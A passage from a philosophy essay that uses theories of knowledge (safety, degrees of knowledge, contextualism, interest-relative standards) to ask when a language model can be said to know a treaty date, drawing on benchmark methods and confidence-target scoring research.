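It is harder to say how far the neighbourhood extends. Pritchard counts every belief formed on the same basis, and Williamson's condition is broader still. Bin Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses a counterexample to both, in which Mia asks the football fans in a bar how a match ended. A customer tells her, correctly, that it was a draw. The fans in this bar are reliable about who won, lost or drew, but they often get the score wrong, and the customer could easily have given her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, even though she could easily have formed a false belief about the score.

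We can draw the same distinction in the treaty record. Suppose that 20 of the model's 24 wrong answers were 1889 and the other four were 1878. The model then gave the right decade on 96 of 100 prompts. The 20 answers of 1889 don't count against the claim that it knows the decade, so a tester has to choose a question before computing a degree of safety.

Bin Zhao doubts that any rule for choosing the relevant propositions will work everywhere. One of his cases concerns Roger, whose friend Novak says he works for MI6. Novak is reliable about everything there except that he wrongly believes the service keeps living brains in vats. To hide this from Roger, he assures him that it does not. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak's lie cancels out his error. Since Novak will always tell this lie and is reliable about everything else, Roger could not easily have picked up a false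 belief about the service from him. A defender of safety might reply that Roger could easily have formed a false belief about what Novak thinks, but Bin Zhao argues that counting such beliefs gives the wrong verdict in other cases. A model can also reach a right answer through two errors that cancel out, and measuring its share of right answers would not reveal this.

### Whether knowledge itself comes in degrees

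Safety clearly comes in degrees, but it does not follow that knowledge does, and most epistemologists think knowledge does not. As Hetherington (2005) describes their view in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, knowledge has a threshold. Once a true belief has enough support to be knowledge, further support improves the believer's position but not the knowledge. On this view, a model that is right in 99% of close cases may know the year when one that is right in 76% does not, but if both know it, neither knows it better. Hetherington defends the rival view that knowledge is a spectrum, so two people can know the same fact and one can know it better.

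Hetherington's argument starts with an ordinary person and a surgeon who both know that they have two hands. The surgeon knows far more about how she has them, including how the tendons and veins are arranged. Hetherington claims that anyone who knows that something is so also knows, to some extent, how it is so, because the bare fact is the smallest part of how it is so. Conversely, anyone who knows to any extent how it is so knows that it is so. He concludes that the two are the same knowledge. Since knowing how something is so plainly comes in degrees, knowing that it is so must too.

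The weak step in the argument is inferring that two things are the same because they always occur together. Shape and size always occur together, but a ball does not get rounder as it grows. An opponent can say that the surgeon knows more facts about her hands, but that she and everyone else know equally well that she has two. Hetherington replies that knowing a fact nearly always includes knowing more than that fact. That may well be true of people, but the reply assumes that the two are the same, which his opponent denies.

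A model's place on Hetherington's spectrum depends on how much else it knows about the treaty, so the spectrum is closer to Xu and colleagues' neighbour score than to the scale on which the treaty model scored 0.76. (In an earlier book, *Good Knowledge, Bad Knowledge*, he graded knowledge by the strength of its justification instead.) A date learnt by rote, with no understanding of anything around it, would count as knowledge of the lowest grade, which later learning could enrich. But Hetherington leaves open what it takes to have even that grade of knowledge, so his theory does not settle whether a model that loses the date in another language knows the date at all.

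A well-known argument against degrees of knowledge comes from grammar. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability* (2005), observes that words for things that come in degrees usually allow comparison. One wall is taller than another, and one person regrets a remark more than another does. But nobody says that Hannah "very much knows" that she is poor, or that she "knows it more" than Frank does. Stanley was arguing against contextualism, some versions of which link "know" to a scale of strength, but his argument is as much a problem for Hetherington. If knowledge had degrees, we would expect people to have found a way to talk about them.

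People say that someone knows a thing "very well". Stanley takes this as mere emphasis on the claim that the person knows it. In *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, Dutant (2007) disagrees and collects examples from newspapers and websites. One writer remarks that women's basketball has come a long way and that the coach knows this better than her players. Another says that one baseball man knows "even better" than another that a certain pitcher's durability matters. The word "even" implies that both men know it, so the comparison is genuine.

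Dutant nevertheless agrees with Stanley that knowledge itself does not come in degrees. A thesis can be half written or well written, but these are different scales. Once it is completely written, improving it does not make it more written. He argues that "well" after "know" likewise introduces a separate scale, plausibly the amount of evidence behind the knowledge.

Blome-Tillmann, by contrast, denies that grammar is a reliable guide to scales. His example in *The Indexicality of 'Knowledge'* (2006) is "snore". A noise that counts as snoring in a concert hall may count only as heavy breathing in a sleeping car, so the word depends on a scale of loudness. Yet in English "snores more" means "snores more often", and to compare loudness one has to say "more loudly". The French verb *ronfler* can express a difference in loudness without an adverb. "Know" may likewise be tied to a scale that English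 expresses only in phrases such as "with better evidence".

Even so, he does not conclude that knowledge comes in degrees, only that we can rank states of knowledge by strength. In the later article, Blome-Tillmann recommends a comparison with the word "always" instead. On this account, a person knows something if the evidence rules out every possibility of error except those one may properly ignore, and "every" does not come in degrees.

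The comparison with "always" fits the treaty record rather well. "The model always gives 1887" is false because of 24 exceptions, and it would be just as false with one, but a tester can still count the exceptions. The tester can therefore report a degree of safety without taking a side on whether knowledge comes in degrees. The grammatical evidence should not settle that question anyway. As Hetherington remarks, nobody is "knowinger" than anyone else about how to swim, though everyone agrees that practical skill comes in degrees.

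### Graded labels in use

Language model researchers adopted grades of knowledge without waiting for this debate to end, because they had a practical question about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a selected set of examples. They wanted to know what happens when those examples contain facts that are new to the model. To find out, they had to sort facts by how well the model already knew them.

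*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) introduced SliCK, a method that sorts facts into four categories by how consistently a model gets them right: HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown. The method puts each question to the model several times, each time after a different set of sample questions with answers. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which reuses the method, a fact is HighlyKnown if the model gets it right with every set and Unknown if it never does. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown cover different levels of consistency in between.

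These labels partly predict which facts a model gets right after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned model got more than 95% of the HighlyKnown facts right and did progressively worse on MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown ones. When the labels were based on fewer than ten arrangements, the model later answered more of the questions labelled Unknown correctly, which suggests that the shorter test had missed some of what it knew. The 2026 study holds out some HighlyKnown facts, trains the model on Unknown ones, and then checks how many of the held-out facts the model now gets wrong.

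KScope (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also records whether a model's errors have a pattern. In an example with three possible answers, one model gives them in the proportions 45%, 45% and 10%, and another in the proportions 60%, 20% and 20%. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is about 1.37 bits for both, even though the first model gives two answers equally often and the second clearly favours one.

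KScope therefore looks for the model's modes, the answers that share the highest probability. A single mode makes the knowledge "consistent", and several modes, though not all the possible answers, make it "conflicting". Either kind is "correct" if the right answer is among the modes and "wrong" if it is not. This gives four statuses. The fifth, "absent", applies when no answer stands out. Since nobody can observe the true probabilities directly, Xiao and colleagues estimate them from 100 step-by-step answers to 20 paraphrases of the question, and then run four statistical tests in order:

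1. If the model refuses to answer, or gives an answer that is not among the options, significantly more than half the time, its knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers do not differ significantly from even guessing among the options, its knowledge is also absent.
3. If two of the three options fit the pattern of a shared first place better than even guessing does, the third drops out. If no pair does, the status is again absent.
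4. If one of the remaining two is significantly more frequent than the other, the knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Suppose the treaty tester offers three years and gets 76 answers of 1887, 20 of 1889 and 4 of 1878. There are no invalid answers, and the spread is far from even. The third step eliminates 1878. In the fourth, 76 to 20 is much too lopsided for a tie, so the model has consistent correct knowledge, the highest status. It would keep that status with 60, 35 and 5 answers but drop to conflicting correct with 50, 45 and 5.

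"Consistent" therefore means only that the model gives one answer significantly more often than the others, and a consistent model can still make 40 errors in 100. The result may also depend on the number of samples. A preference of 54 to 46 is not significant in 100 answers, but 540 to 460 is significant in 1,000, so a longer test could change a model's status from conflicting to consistent even though its preference is the same. In a trial with one model and one set of questions, Xiao and colleagues found that the statuses stabilised after about 100 samples, which is reassuring for typical questions but not for those where the split is close.

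They applied KScope to nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions, one on cancer treatments, one on other medical research and two on general knowledge. Consistent correct was the most common status for most models. Its share was higher for larger models in each family, and lower on the medical sets than on the general ones. When the prompt included a text with evidence for the right answer, the share rose for every model and every set of questions.

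The distinction between statuses also helped in correcting errors. Controlled shortening of the supporting text helped in every status except consistent wrong, where models responded better to information about the source's credibility. A score of 0 for "never right" would have grouped a model that has a settled wrong answer with one that merely guesses badly, although the two need different treatment. All of the supporting texts pointed to the truth, however, so a KScope status does not measure how well an answer would hold up against a misleading text.

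These labels correspond to different views of knowledge, although their inventors did not design them for that purpose.

| Label or score | What it takes | The treaty answer | Closest philosophical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right under every arrangement tested | Does not qualify | Strict safety, within the tested range |
| MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown | Right under some arrangements | One of these two | Degrees of safety |
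| Consistent correct | The right answer is the clear favourite | Qualifies | True belief |
| Neighbour score | Right about the fact and related facts | 0.45 on the earlier figures | Hetherington's spectrum |

The third row shows how an answer with 24 failures in 100 can get the top rating. KScope checks whether the model has a clear favourite among possible answers, which is roughly what one would expect of a belief, and whether that favourite is true. It does not check whether errors are absent or remote, which is what separates knowledge from a lucky hit. HighlyKnown comes closer to checking this, but only for the kind of prompt that the researchers tried. A fact can be HighlyKnown when the model is questioned in English after a few helpful sample questions, and the model can still abandon it when a user misremembers it.

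A single grade also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a third model fails on 24 of the 40 direct English questions and gets everything else right. It also gets 76 of 100 answers right, and if its wrong years are the same as before, KScope gives it the same status as the original model. But someone who asks it a plain question in English gets the right year 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. With the weights used earlier, it would score 0.58 instead of 0.855. The third model might need a fix for direct questions, whereas the original needs work on the other language and on its deference to users. A developer could not work out which to start with from the figure 0.76 or the status "consistent correct".

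## Standards set by the person who says the model knows

Most people say that a model knows the year or that it doesn't, without giving figures. Two people may say opposite things about the same model, and contextualists hold that both can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) explains that, on their view, a sentence containing the word "know" expresses a complete claim only relative to a standard. The situation of the speaker, called the attributor, sets that standard.

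Contextualists think that what "know" expresses depends on the speaker's situation, much as "I'm hungry" expresses one claim when Ann says it and another when Bob does. That difference has nothing to do with the nature of hunger. Contextualism is likewise a theory of what people say when they use the word "know", and it leaves open what knowledge is. Its opponents, the invariantists, deny that the speaker's situation affects the standard for knowing.

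### The airport case

Much of the everyday evidence for contextualism comes from examples like Stewart Cohen's 1999 airport case. Mary and John are at the Los Angeles airport, considering a flight to New York. They overhear someone ask a passenger, Smith, whether he knows if the flight stops in Chicago. Smith looks at the itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows that it does. Mary and John have to meet an important business contact at the Chicago airport. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, or that the schedule could have changed at the last minute. They agree that Smith doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline.

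If Smith's claim to know that the flight stops in Chicago is false, so are many ordinary claims to know, since people seldom have better evidence than a printed itinerary. If Mary and John are wrong to deny that Smith knows, they should say that he knows but that they still need to check, which Cohen finds hard to make sense of. Cohen thinks Smith meets an ordinary standard for knowledge but not a stricter one, so neither Smith's claim nor Mary and John's denial is false.

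Invariantists explain Mary's denial that Smith knows in other ways. Kent Bach suggests that Mary cannot credit Smith with knowledge because she is not sure herself that the flight stops in Chicago. This is plausible for Mary, but not for the treaty tester, who is certain that the year is 1887 and may still hesitate to say that the model knows it. Patrick Rysiew and others argue that Mary's denial, whether or not it is literally true, is a useful way to convey that she still needs to check despite Smith's evidence. This explanation fits the tester equally well, so the example alone cannot settle which side is right.

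### How the standard moves

Three people might use the treaty model in different ways. A quiz player types the question in plain English, with a round of drinks at stake. A clinician in a memory clinic tests retired history teachers on dates they used to teach, and usually types the patient's answer into the prompt along with the question. An auditor has to decide whether to certify the model for public use in more than one language.

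Contextualists rarely discuss prompts, so their theories need some adapting. *The epistemic significance of modal factors* (Newton, 2020) offers a convenient version, describing how safety itself could depend on context, with the conversation helping to decide which cases are close. "The model knows the year" then means that the model gets the year right in every case the speaker isn't allowed to ignore. Before anyone raises a doubt, the three speakers' positions are roughly as follows.

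| Speaker | Errors the speaker may ignore | What "the model knows the year" expresses | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz player | Those in the other language, those after a wrong suggestion, and the two odd English wordings | It gets the year right in reply to an ordinary English question | Yes |
| Clinician | Those in the other language | It gets the year right in English, even if the prompt contains a patient's mistake | No, with 16 errors in 80 prompts |
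| Auditor | None in the record | It gets the year right under all four conditions | No, with 24 errors in 100 prompts |

Cohen explains such differences by a rule of salience. Justification comes in degrees, and the subject's reasons must be good enough to rule out the possible errors that stand out in the attributor's situation. No error stands out for the quiz player. Patients' mistakes stand out for the clinician, who deals with them every day, and failures of all kinds stand out for the auditor, whose job is to look for them. The rule suits Smith, who has an itinerary in his hand, better than it suits a model that gives a year and no reasons. The test record could be a reason to trust the answer, but only the tester has that reason.

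*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) explains knowledge in terms of possibilities instead of justification. The subject's evidence must rule out every possibility of error except those that we, the people discussing the subject's knowledge, are properly ignoring. This is the account that Blome-Tillmann compares with the word "always". If the model attaches a warning about its dates, the warning doesn't affect what the quiz player can truly say, so long as the quiz player pays no attention to it.

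Under Lewis's rules, nobody may ignore what is actually the case, so the clinician who has just typed in a patient's wrong year cannot set such prompts aside. Nor may anyone ignore a possibility that saliently resembles one they may not ignore. The two odd English wordings are much like the wording that worked, so this rule seems to stop the quiz player from ignoring them. Lewis's example of Bill, who gambles away all his spare cash, suggests a way out. While we are pitying Bill for his habits, we can truly say we know that he will never be rich, but we no longer can once somebody mentions that he might win the lottery. The quiz player, who has not thought about wordings, is in the same position as we are before anyone mentions the lottery.

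The Rule of Attention moves the standard most. Under this rule, we cannot properly ignore a possibility while we are attending to it, because we are not ignoring it at all. Suppose a friend at the quiz remarks that the model is hopeless in other languages. The player can no longer truly say that the model knows the year, even though the next question will also be in English. The clinician would also lose her one exemption if someone made the same remark to her. The auditor has no exemptions within the record, but may still ignore the far-fetched possibility that a prankster is typing the model's replies, until someone mentions it.

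Lewis's rule seems to make it too easy to undermine a claim to know something. In an example from Blome-Tillmann's *Knowledge and Presuppositions*, a parent sees a teenage son climb out of his window at night. The next morning the son asks how the parent knows, since it was late and the parent might have dreamed it. By Lewis's rule, the parent would have to concede the point. Blome-Tillmann bases the rule on what speakers presuppose instead of what they attend to. Speakers may not ignore a possibility that is compatible with what they presuppose, and they presuppose something if they are disposed to talk as if they believed that everyone in the conversation accepted it. The parent can therefore hear the suggestion about the dream, decline to take it seriously and still know that the son climbed out.

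Likewise, the quiz player can answer, "We're playing in English," and carry on. The claim stays true if the friend accepts this, but if the friend refuses, they no longer presuppose the same things, and Blome-Tillmann thinks it is unclear whether "knows" applies in such cases. The clinician gains less from the new rule, because she does type in patients' mistakes, and the rule doesn't let her ignore what actually happens. More troublingly, an auditor and a developer who both want the model to pass could agree to take English-only use for granted, which might make "the model knows the year" true in their conversation even though the model hasn't improved.

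Testers face a related problem because they always know the right answer. In a later chapter, *Presuppositional Epistemic Contextualism and the Problem of Known Presuppositions*, Blome-Tillmann gives counterexamples to his own account that arise when speakers know their presuppositions are true. If testers take it for granted that the year is 1887, they ignore every possibility in which it is some other year, and a model that had merely guessed 1887 would seem to count as knowing the answer. Blome-Tillmann adds a rule to deal with such cases.

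### The same words in a report and in a clinic

Suppose a developer tests the model on ordinary English questions and writes in a benchmark report, "The model knows the year of the treaty." This is true by the standard of the report's first readers. The clinician reads the report and repeats the sentence word for word to a new colleague, who is about to type in patients' wrong answers. The sentence is false by the standard of the clinic, even though the developer tested the model properly and the clinician read the report correctly.

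Williamson and John Hawthorne see a problem for contextualism in the way people store the information that someone knows something and pass it on to others whose standards differ. Invariantists can treat this as a reason to reject the theory, but it also gives contextualists a reason to leave "knows" out of reports that people with different standards will read. "Right on 38 of 40 direct questions in English" expresses the same claim in a clinic as in a laboratory. Lewis would hardly object, since he calls attributions of knowledge "a very sloppy way of conveying very incomplete information" about which possibilities the evidence has eliminated, and defends them only as quick and easy.

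David Henderson's version of contextualism implies that the developer is at fault. He holds that a central use of "knows" is to certify people as good sources of information. When we certify a source for a group with one practical project, the standard can depend on that group's interests. When we certify it for anybody who might use the information, the source must be able to rule out the errors that matter to any of them, including those with most to lose. A public benchmark report is for anybody, so by this standard the developer's sentence was false when it was written. The standard is sensible for published reports, though there would be few facts that their authors could truly say a model knows.

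### Settling the standard beforehand

Engineers already have a way to keep standards from varying between speakers. *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025), a memorandum for NASA, uses contextualism to explain when people know that a car or an aircraft is safe in the everyday sense. In its example, John reads expert reviews, studies crash tests and takes a test drive, then buys a car and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, who designed part of the car's safety system, says that he doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she doesn't fully understand how her part fits in with the rest of the car.

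Chen describes a standard as the set of possible failures that someone has to rule out. Jeanine's set is larger than John's because it is her job to think about unlikely failures, so both can be speaking truly. If the subject's own situation fixed the standard, John, a layman, would know that the car is safe because his standard is low, while Jeanine, an engineer who helped to design it, would not know because hers is high. Chen takes this as a reason to think that the attributor sets the standard instead. John and Jeanine can still disagree about whose standard is better, since a small reduction in risk may not justify what it takes to be more certain.

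Regulation gives car manufacturers and buyers a shared standard. Regulators and manufacturers agree on which failures a manufacturer has to rule out, and a buyer who knows that a car has passed can rule out many failures he could never have checked for himself. Chen warns that buyers may become overconfident if the rules cover less than they assume. A certificate for the treaty model would need to list the four conditions and the share of right answers required under each, because a clinician would learn no more from the word "certified" alone than from the claim that the model knows the year.

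The memorandum also warns against counting the same safeguard several times. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. If the computers share an operating system with a bug that stops all of them, they fail together on one flight in 1,000. Three matching answers from one model are like three computers with one operating system. Using different software for each computer reduces the shared risk, but Chen notes that a new component also changes which failures are possible, because it may interact badly with the others. Similarly, a developer who trains the treaty model to resist wrong suggestions has to retest the other three conditions.

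### Objections to a shifting word

Stephen Schiffer objects that if "know" shifts in this way, hardly anyone has noticed, and he finds it implausible that we are so "bamboozled by our own words". Cohen replies that the same thing happens with "flat". A speaker who has called a road flat can notice that every surface has some bumps and conclude that nothing is really flat, without realising that the standard has gone up.

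The comparison with "flat" helps only up to a point. Two people arguing about whether Kansas is flat will stop once they see that one means "without mountains" and the other "without any hills at all". But many people who hear the contextualist's account of "know" still think that Smith and Mary contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contextualists also have to assume speakers are sensitive enough to context to adjust what they say, but not enough to recognise the adjustment when someone points it out. The developer and the clinician are probably easier to reconcile, because once each has listed the prompts they had in mind, they agree about everything in the record and have little left to argue about except the word "know".

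Palle Yourgrau objected in 1983 that contextualism permits absurd conversations. A man says that an animal is a zebra, then admits, when asked, that he cannot rule out a cleverly painted mule. When his questioner concludes that he never knew it was a zebra, he insists that he did know before the question but no longer does. DeRose answers that contextualism does not permit this reply. The question has raised the standard, and by the new standard the man did not know earlier either. He may still say that the words "I know it is a zebra" would have been true if he had said them before the question. Nikola Kompa, who is sympathetic to contextualism, still calls this sort of remark an unpleasant consequence of it.

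Some language models give up a right answer when a user questions it, so "it knew until you asked" can have an ordinary meaning for them. In the zebra case, the question changes only the standard for using the word "know". An auditor who reports that, after a challenge, a model no longer knows the year should say whether the model changed its answer or the auditor applied a stricter standard.

Sosa's deeper objection is that even if "know" shifts, this tells us little about knowledge. He argues that we can't infer whether people know anything from the fact that they speak truly when they say "I know" in ordinary situations, and the question was whether they know anything. Cohen replies that scepticism is troubling because it suggests we have been speaking falsely all along, and contextualism lets us avoid that conclusion. For Sosa, this still only defends the truth of what we say, whereas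 he wanted to defend the claim that we know things. Blome-Tillmann has a better answer, because on his account a philosophical discussion need not raise the standard. Philosophers who decline to take the sceptic's possibilities seriously can truly say that people know things.

Sosa's point partly holds in the treaty example, because contextualism explains how the quiz player and the auditor can both speak truly but does not establish that either of them does. To establish that, we also need the test record and an account of what meeting a standard involves, such as the safety condition. Anyone who asks whether the model really knows the year is also speaking in some context, so the contextualist can fairly ask which errors that person wants to exclude.

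### Whether other cases bear on the truth

Newton argues that the safety condition may conflict with intellectualism, the view that only truth-relevant factors can make the difference between a true belief and knowledge. A factor is truth-relevant if it affects the probability that the belief is true, as good evidence does and the believer's month of birth does not. Many epistemologists accept intellectualism, and they usually assume that safety is truth-relevant.

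Hannah believes that her bank will be open on Saturday because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version of the story, little depends on whether she is right. In the other, more does, and her wife mentions that banks sometimes change their hours. If the conversation helps determine which possibilities count as close, this remark makes changed hours a close possibility, and Hannah's belief is no longer safe, even though the remark doesn't affect the chance that the bank will be open.

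Contextualists can accept this more easily than safety theorists can. DeRose says that non-truth-relevant factors affect only which relation the word "knows" refers to, and that truth-relevant factors alone determine whether Hannah stands in that relation to the fact. Safety theorists mostly claim to describe knowledge itself. If they let closeness vary with the conversation, they must say that Hannah loses knowledge because of something that doesn't make her belief any less likely to be true.

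Newton suggests a possible rescue, which is to measure probability only over the cases that matter in the conversation. Hannah's evidence then gives a probability of 1 before her wife speaks and less than 1 afterwards. The treaty record shows much the same pattern. Without the two odd wordings, 58 prompts are relevant for the quiz player, and the model gets all of them right. After the friend's remark about other languages, it gets 70 of 78 right, or about 90%, and when all four conditions are included, it gets 76% right.

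The model really is right more often on some sets of prompts than on others. But if the quiz player has already asked in English and received the answer 1887, a remark about other languages doesn't make that answer less likely to be correct. The defence works only if the probability changes with the topic of conversation. A safety theorist can avoid the problem more simply by denying that mentioning a case makes it closer, as Pritchard does when he leaves conversational contexts out of his condition. Which prompts count as close would then depend on what users could easily have typed, and the friend's remark would matter only if it led someone to ask in another language.

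## Standards set by what is at stake

In the second version of the bank story, Hannah also has more to lose if the bank is closed. On the interest-relative view, the higher stakes alone can determine whether she knows it will be open, even if her wife never mentions changed hours. Epistemologists often call this view pragmatic encroachment. John Hawthorne (who later argued against it), Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath developed the best-known versions.

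### From reliance to stakes

Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, start from a link between knowing and acting: if you know something, you can rely on it. In Hawthorne and Stanley's version, you know something only if it is appropriate to use it as a premise when you decide what to do. Fantl and McGrath themselves prefer to say that what you know is well enough supported to be among your reasons for action. In outline, their argument has three steps:

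1. Knowing something requires a position strong enough for relying on it.
2. Whether a position is strong enough for that can vary with the stakes, even if it is a position that is compatible with knowledge.
3. So whether someone knows something can vary with the stakes.

Someone who thinks knowledge requires certainty can reject the second step, since certainty is good enough for any decision. Fantl and McGrath know of no adequate defence of that requirement, so they accept the conclusion, though they say they are reluctant to. The requirement would also mean that language models know nothing, since they sample their answers.

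The argument is clearest in a case with modest stakes from *Interests* (Weatherson 2024). Anisa reads in a reliable history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. The next day she plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences and says whether it is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing otherwise. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". Anisa reasons that both are true, picks the blue one and wins.

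Her choice still seems irrational, because books and memories are occasionally wrong and she took that risk for no extra money. But if she knew the year of the battle during the game, she also knew that blue would pay $50, and then there was nothing wrong with picking it. Weatherson concludes that she knew the year while reading but no longer knew it once she was playing.

This view differs from contextualism in whose interests count. Weatherson compares two principles, under both of which knowing a fact requires that taking it for granted would not change the rational answer to any question of interest. Under the first, the relevant questions are those that interest the speaker, which leads more or less to contextualism; under the second, which Weatherson accepts, they are those that interest the subject. The two are compatible, but if only the second holds, Smith in the airport case can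 know that his flight stops in Chicago if little depends on it for him, however much Mary and John have to lose.

### The reliance threshold

Suppose that acting on an answer brings a gain *g* if the answer is right and a loss *l* if it is wrong, and that not acting brings nothing. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected result of acting on it is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive only if

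p > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. Weatherson states the same rule in odds form, as p / (1 − p) > l / g, and adds that someone who does not meet it does not know. The table applies the rule to the treaty model with a gain of 1 and shows the expected result for the model's weighted score of 0.855 and for its score of 0.95 on direct English questions.

| Loss if wrong | Reliance threshold | Expected result at 0.855 | Expected result at 0.95 |
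|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.71 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.42 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −13.50 | −4.00 |

The weighted score supports relying on the answer up to a loss of about 5.9 times the gain, and the direct English score supports it up to 19 times. Someone about to type a plain English question should use the direct English score, while the weighted score suits an operator deciding for a mix of users. Neither figure is exact. A result of 38 right answers in 40 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 83% and 99%, so when the loss is 9 times the gain, it is uncertain whether the answer clears the 90% threshold.

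The probability should come from a test like this rather than from the model's own estimate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on 87 mathematical conjectures for which a leading model estimated its chance of success. The average forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine. Every forecast was at least 0.5, so someone who trusted the forecasts and stood to lose as much as they could gain would have bet on all 87 and lost 78 times.

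A threshold can be high even when the stakes are low. In Weatherson's example, Darja can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, which she read in a book the day before, and the rules allow her to search the web first. Suppose that searching costs her 50 cents' worth of effort. Compared with searching, answering from memory gains her 50 cents if she is right and loses her $49.50 if she is wrong. The loss is 99 times the gain, so her threshold is 49.50 / 50, or 0.99. The quiz player with a round of drinks at stake is in a similar position if a reference work is within reach.

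Fantl and McGrath claim only that some pairs of cases differ in knowledge because they differ in stakes. Weatherson gives stakes no role of their own, because on his account only the ratio of loss to gain matters. The slogan "the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know" therefore misstates the view.

### Confidence targets

Tests of language models can use the same rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". These benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

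They propose that each question should come with a confidence target *t*. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points. If we put a gain of 1 and a loss of t / (1 − t) into the formula for the reliance threshold, we get *t* back. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The article gives a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

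Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it is likely to do. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. They accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets as long as the instructions state them. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target and declines otherwise. In a later article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues use "open rubric" for evaluations that state how they penalise errors.

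Some tests have an unannounced penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) weighs a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of the 36 models tested.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) chose a penalty of 4, and hence a threshold of 0.8, to score three commercial systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Google's system got more questions right than OpenAI's, 96.8% against 94.8%, but scored lower under the penalty, 0.79 against 0.86. For 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, any answer counted as a mistake, even a true one, and Google's system answered nearly all of them. Without this rule, the gap in scores would shrink from 0.07 to about 0.02, by my calculation from the published figures.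 The third system, which belongs to the company where Do Rosario and colleagues work, came last.

Nobody told these systems about the penalty, so the results show how cautious they are by default but not whether they adapt to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt. At 100 points the threshold for answering is 100/101, or about 0.99, yet the models still answered almost every question.

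The models could have scored much higher by using their own confidence estimates to decide when to answer. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored −0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. If a program had withheld every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold, the score would have been almost zero. Telling the models to use their confidence this way made hardly any difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar failure in 11 leading models with penalties from 1 to 100.

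*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can change this and explained why an earlier attempt had failed. A common training method generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. After both steps, each set becomes 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model learns nothing from the size of the penalty. Only groups that also contain an "I don't know" preserve some information about the penalty's size, and such groups were rare.

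He and colleagues left out the division and gradually reduced the weight of the highest targets to keep training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the highest target. The model did much worse on obscure facts, which are the closest match to a minor treaty. On one set of such questions, even their larger model fell short of the target by an average of 37 points.

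### Whose stakes count

The interest-relative view ties knowledge to the interests of the knower, but if the treaty model gets the year wrong, the user bears the loss. Suppose a quiz player and a lawyer both ask the model directly in English and get the answer 1887. The quiz player would lose as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. The lawyer wants to cite the date in court and would lose 99 times as much as they would gain. The probability that the answer is right is 0.95 for both users, which is above the quiz player's threshold of 0.50 but below the lawyer's threshold of 0.99. There are at least four ways to apply the view to this case.

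| Whose stakes count | Quiz player's question | Lawyer's question |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Stakes don't prevent the model from knowing | Stakes don't prevent the model from knowing |
| The user's, with the user as knower | The quiz player can know | The lawyer does not know |
| The user's, with the model as knower | The model can know | The model does not know |
| Stakes fixed in advance, with a target of 0.9 | The model can know | The model can know |

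The first option is to apply the view literally, which makes it useless here. Weatherson's condition concerns only questions that interest the subject, so a subject without interests meets it automatically. It would then be easier for a model to know something than for a person with the same evidence.

A model's built-in caution is no substitute for the user's stakes. The model may have something like stakes of its own, because its training rewarded some answers and penalised others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a built-in confidence threshold of about 77%, at which it was as likely to decline as to answer, even though the prompt set no threshold. That would suit someone who loses about 3.3 times as much from a mistake as they gain from a right answer. It is too strict for the quiz player and far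 too lenient for the lawyer.

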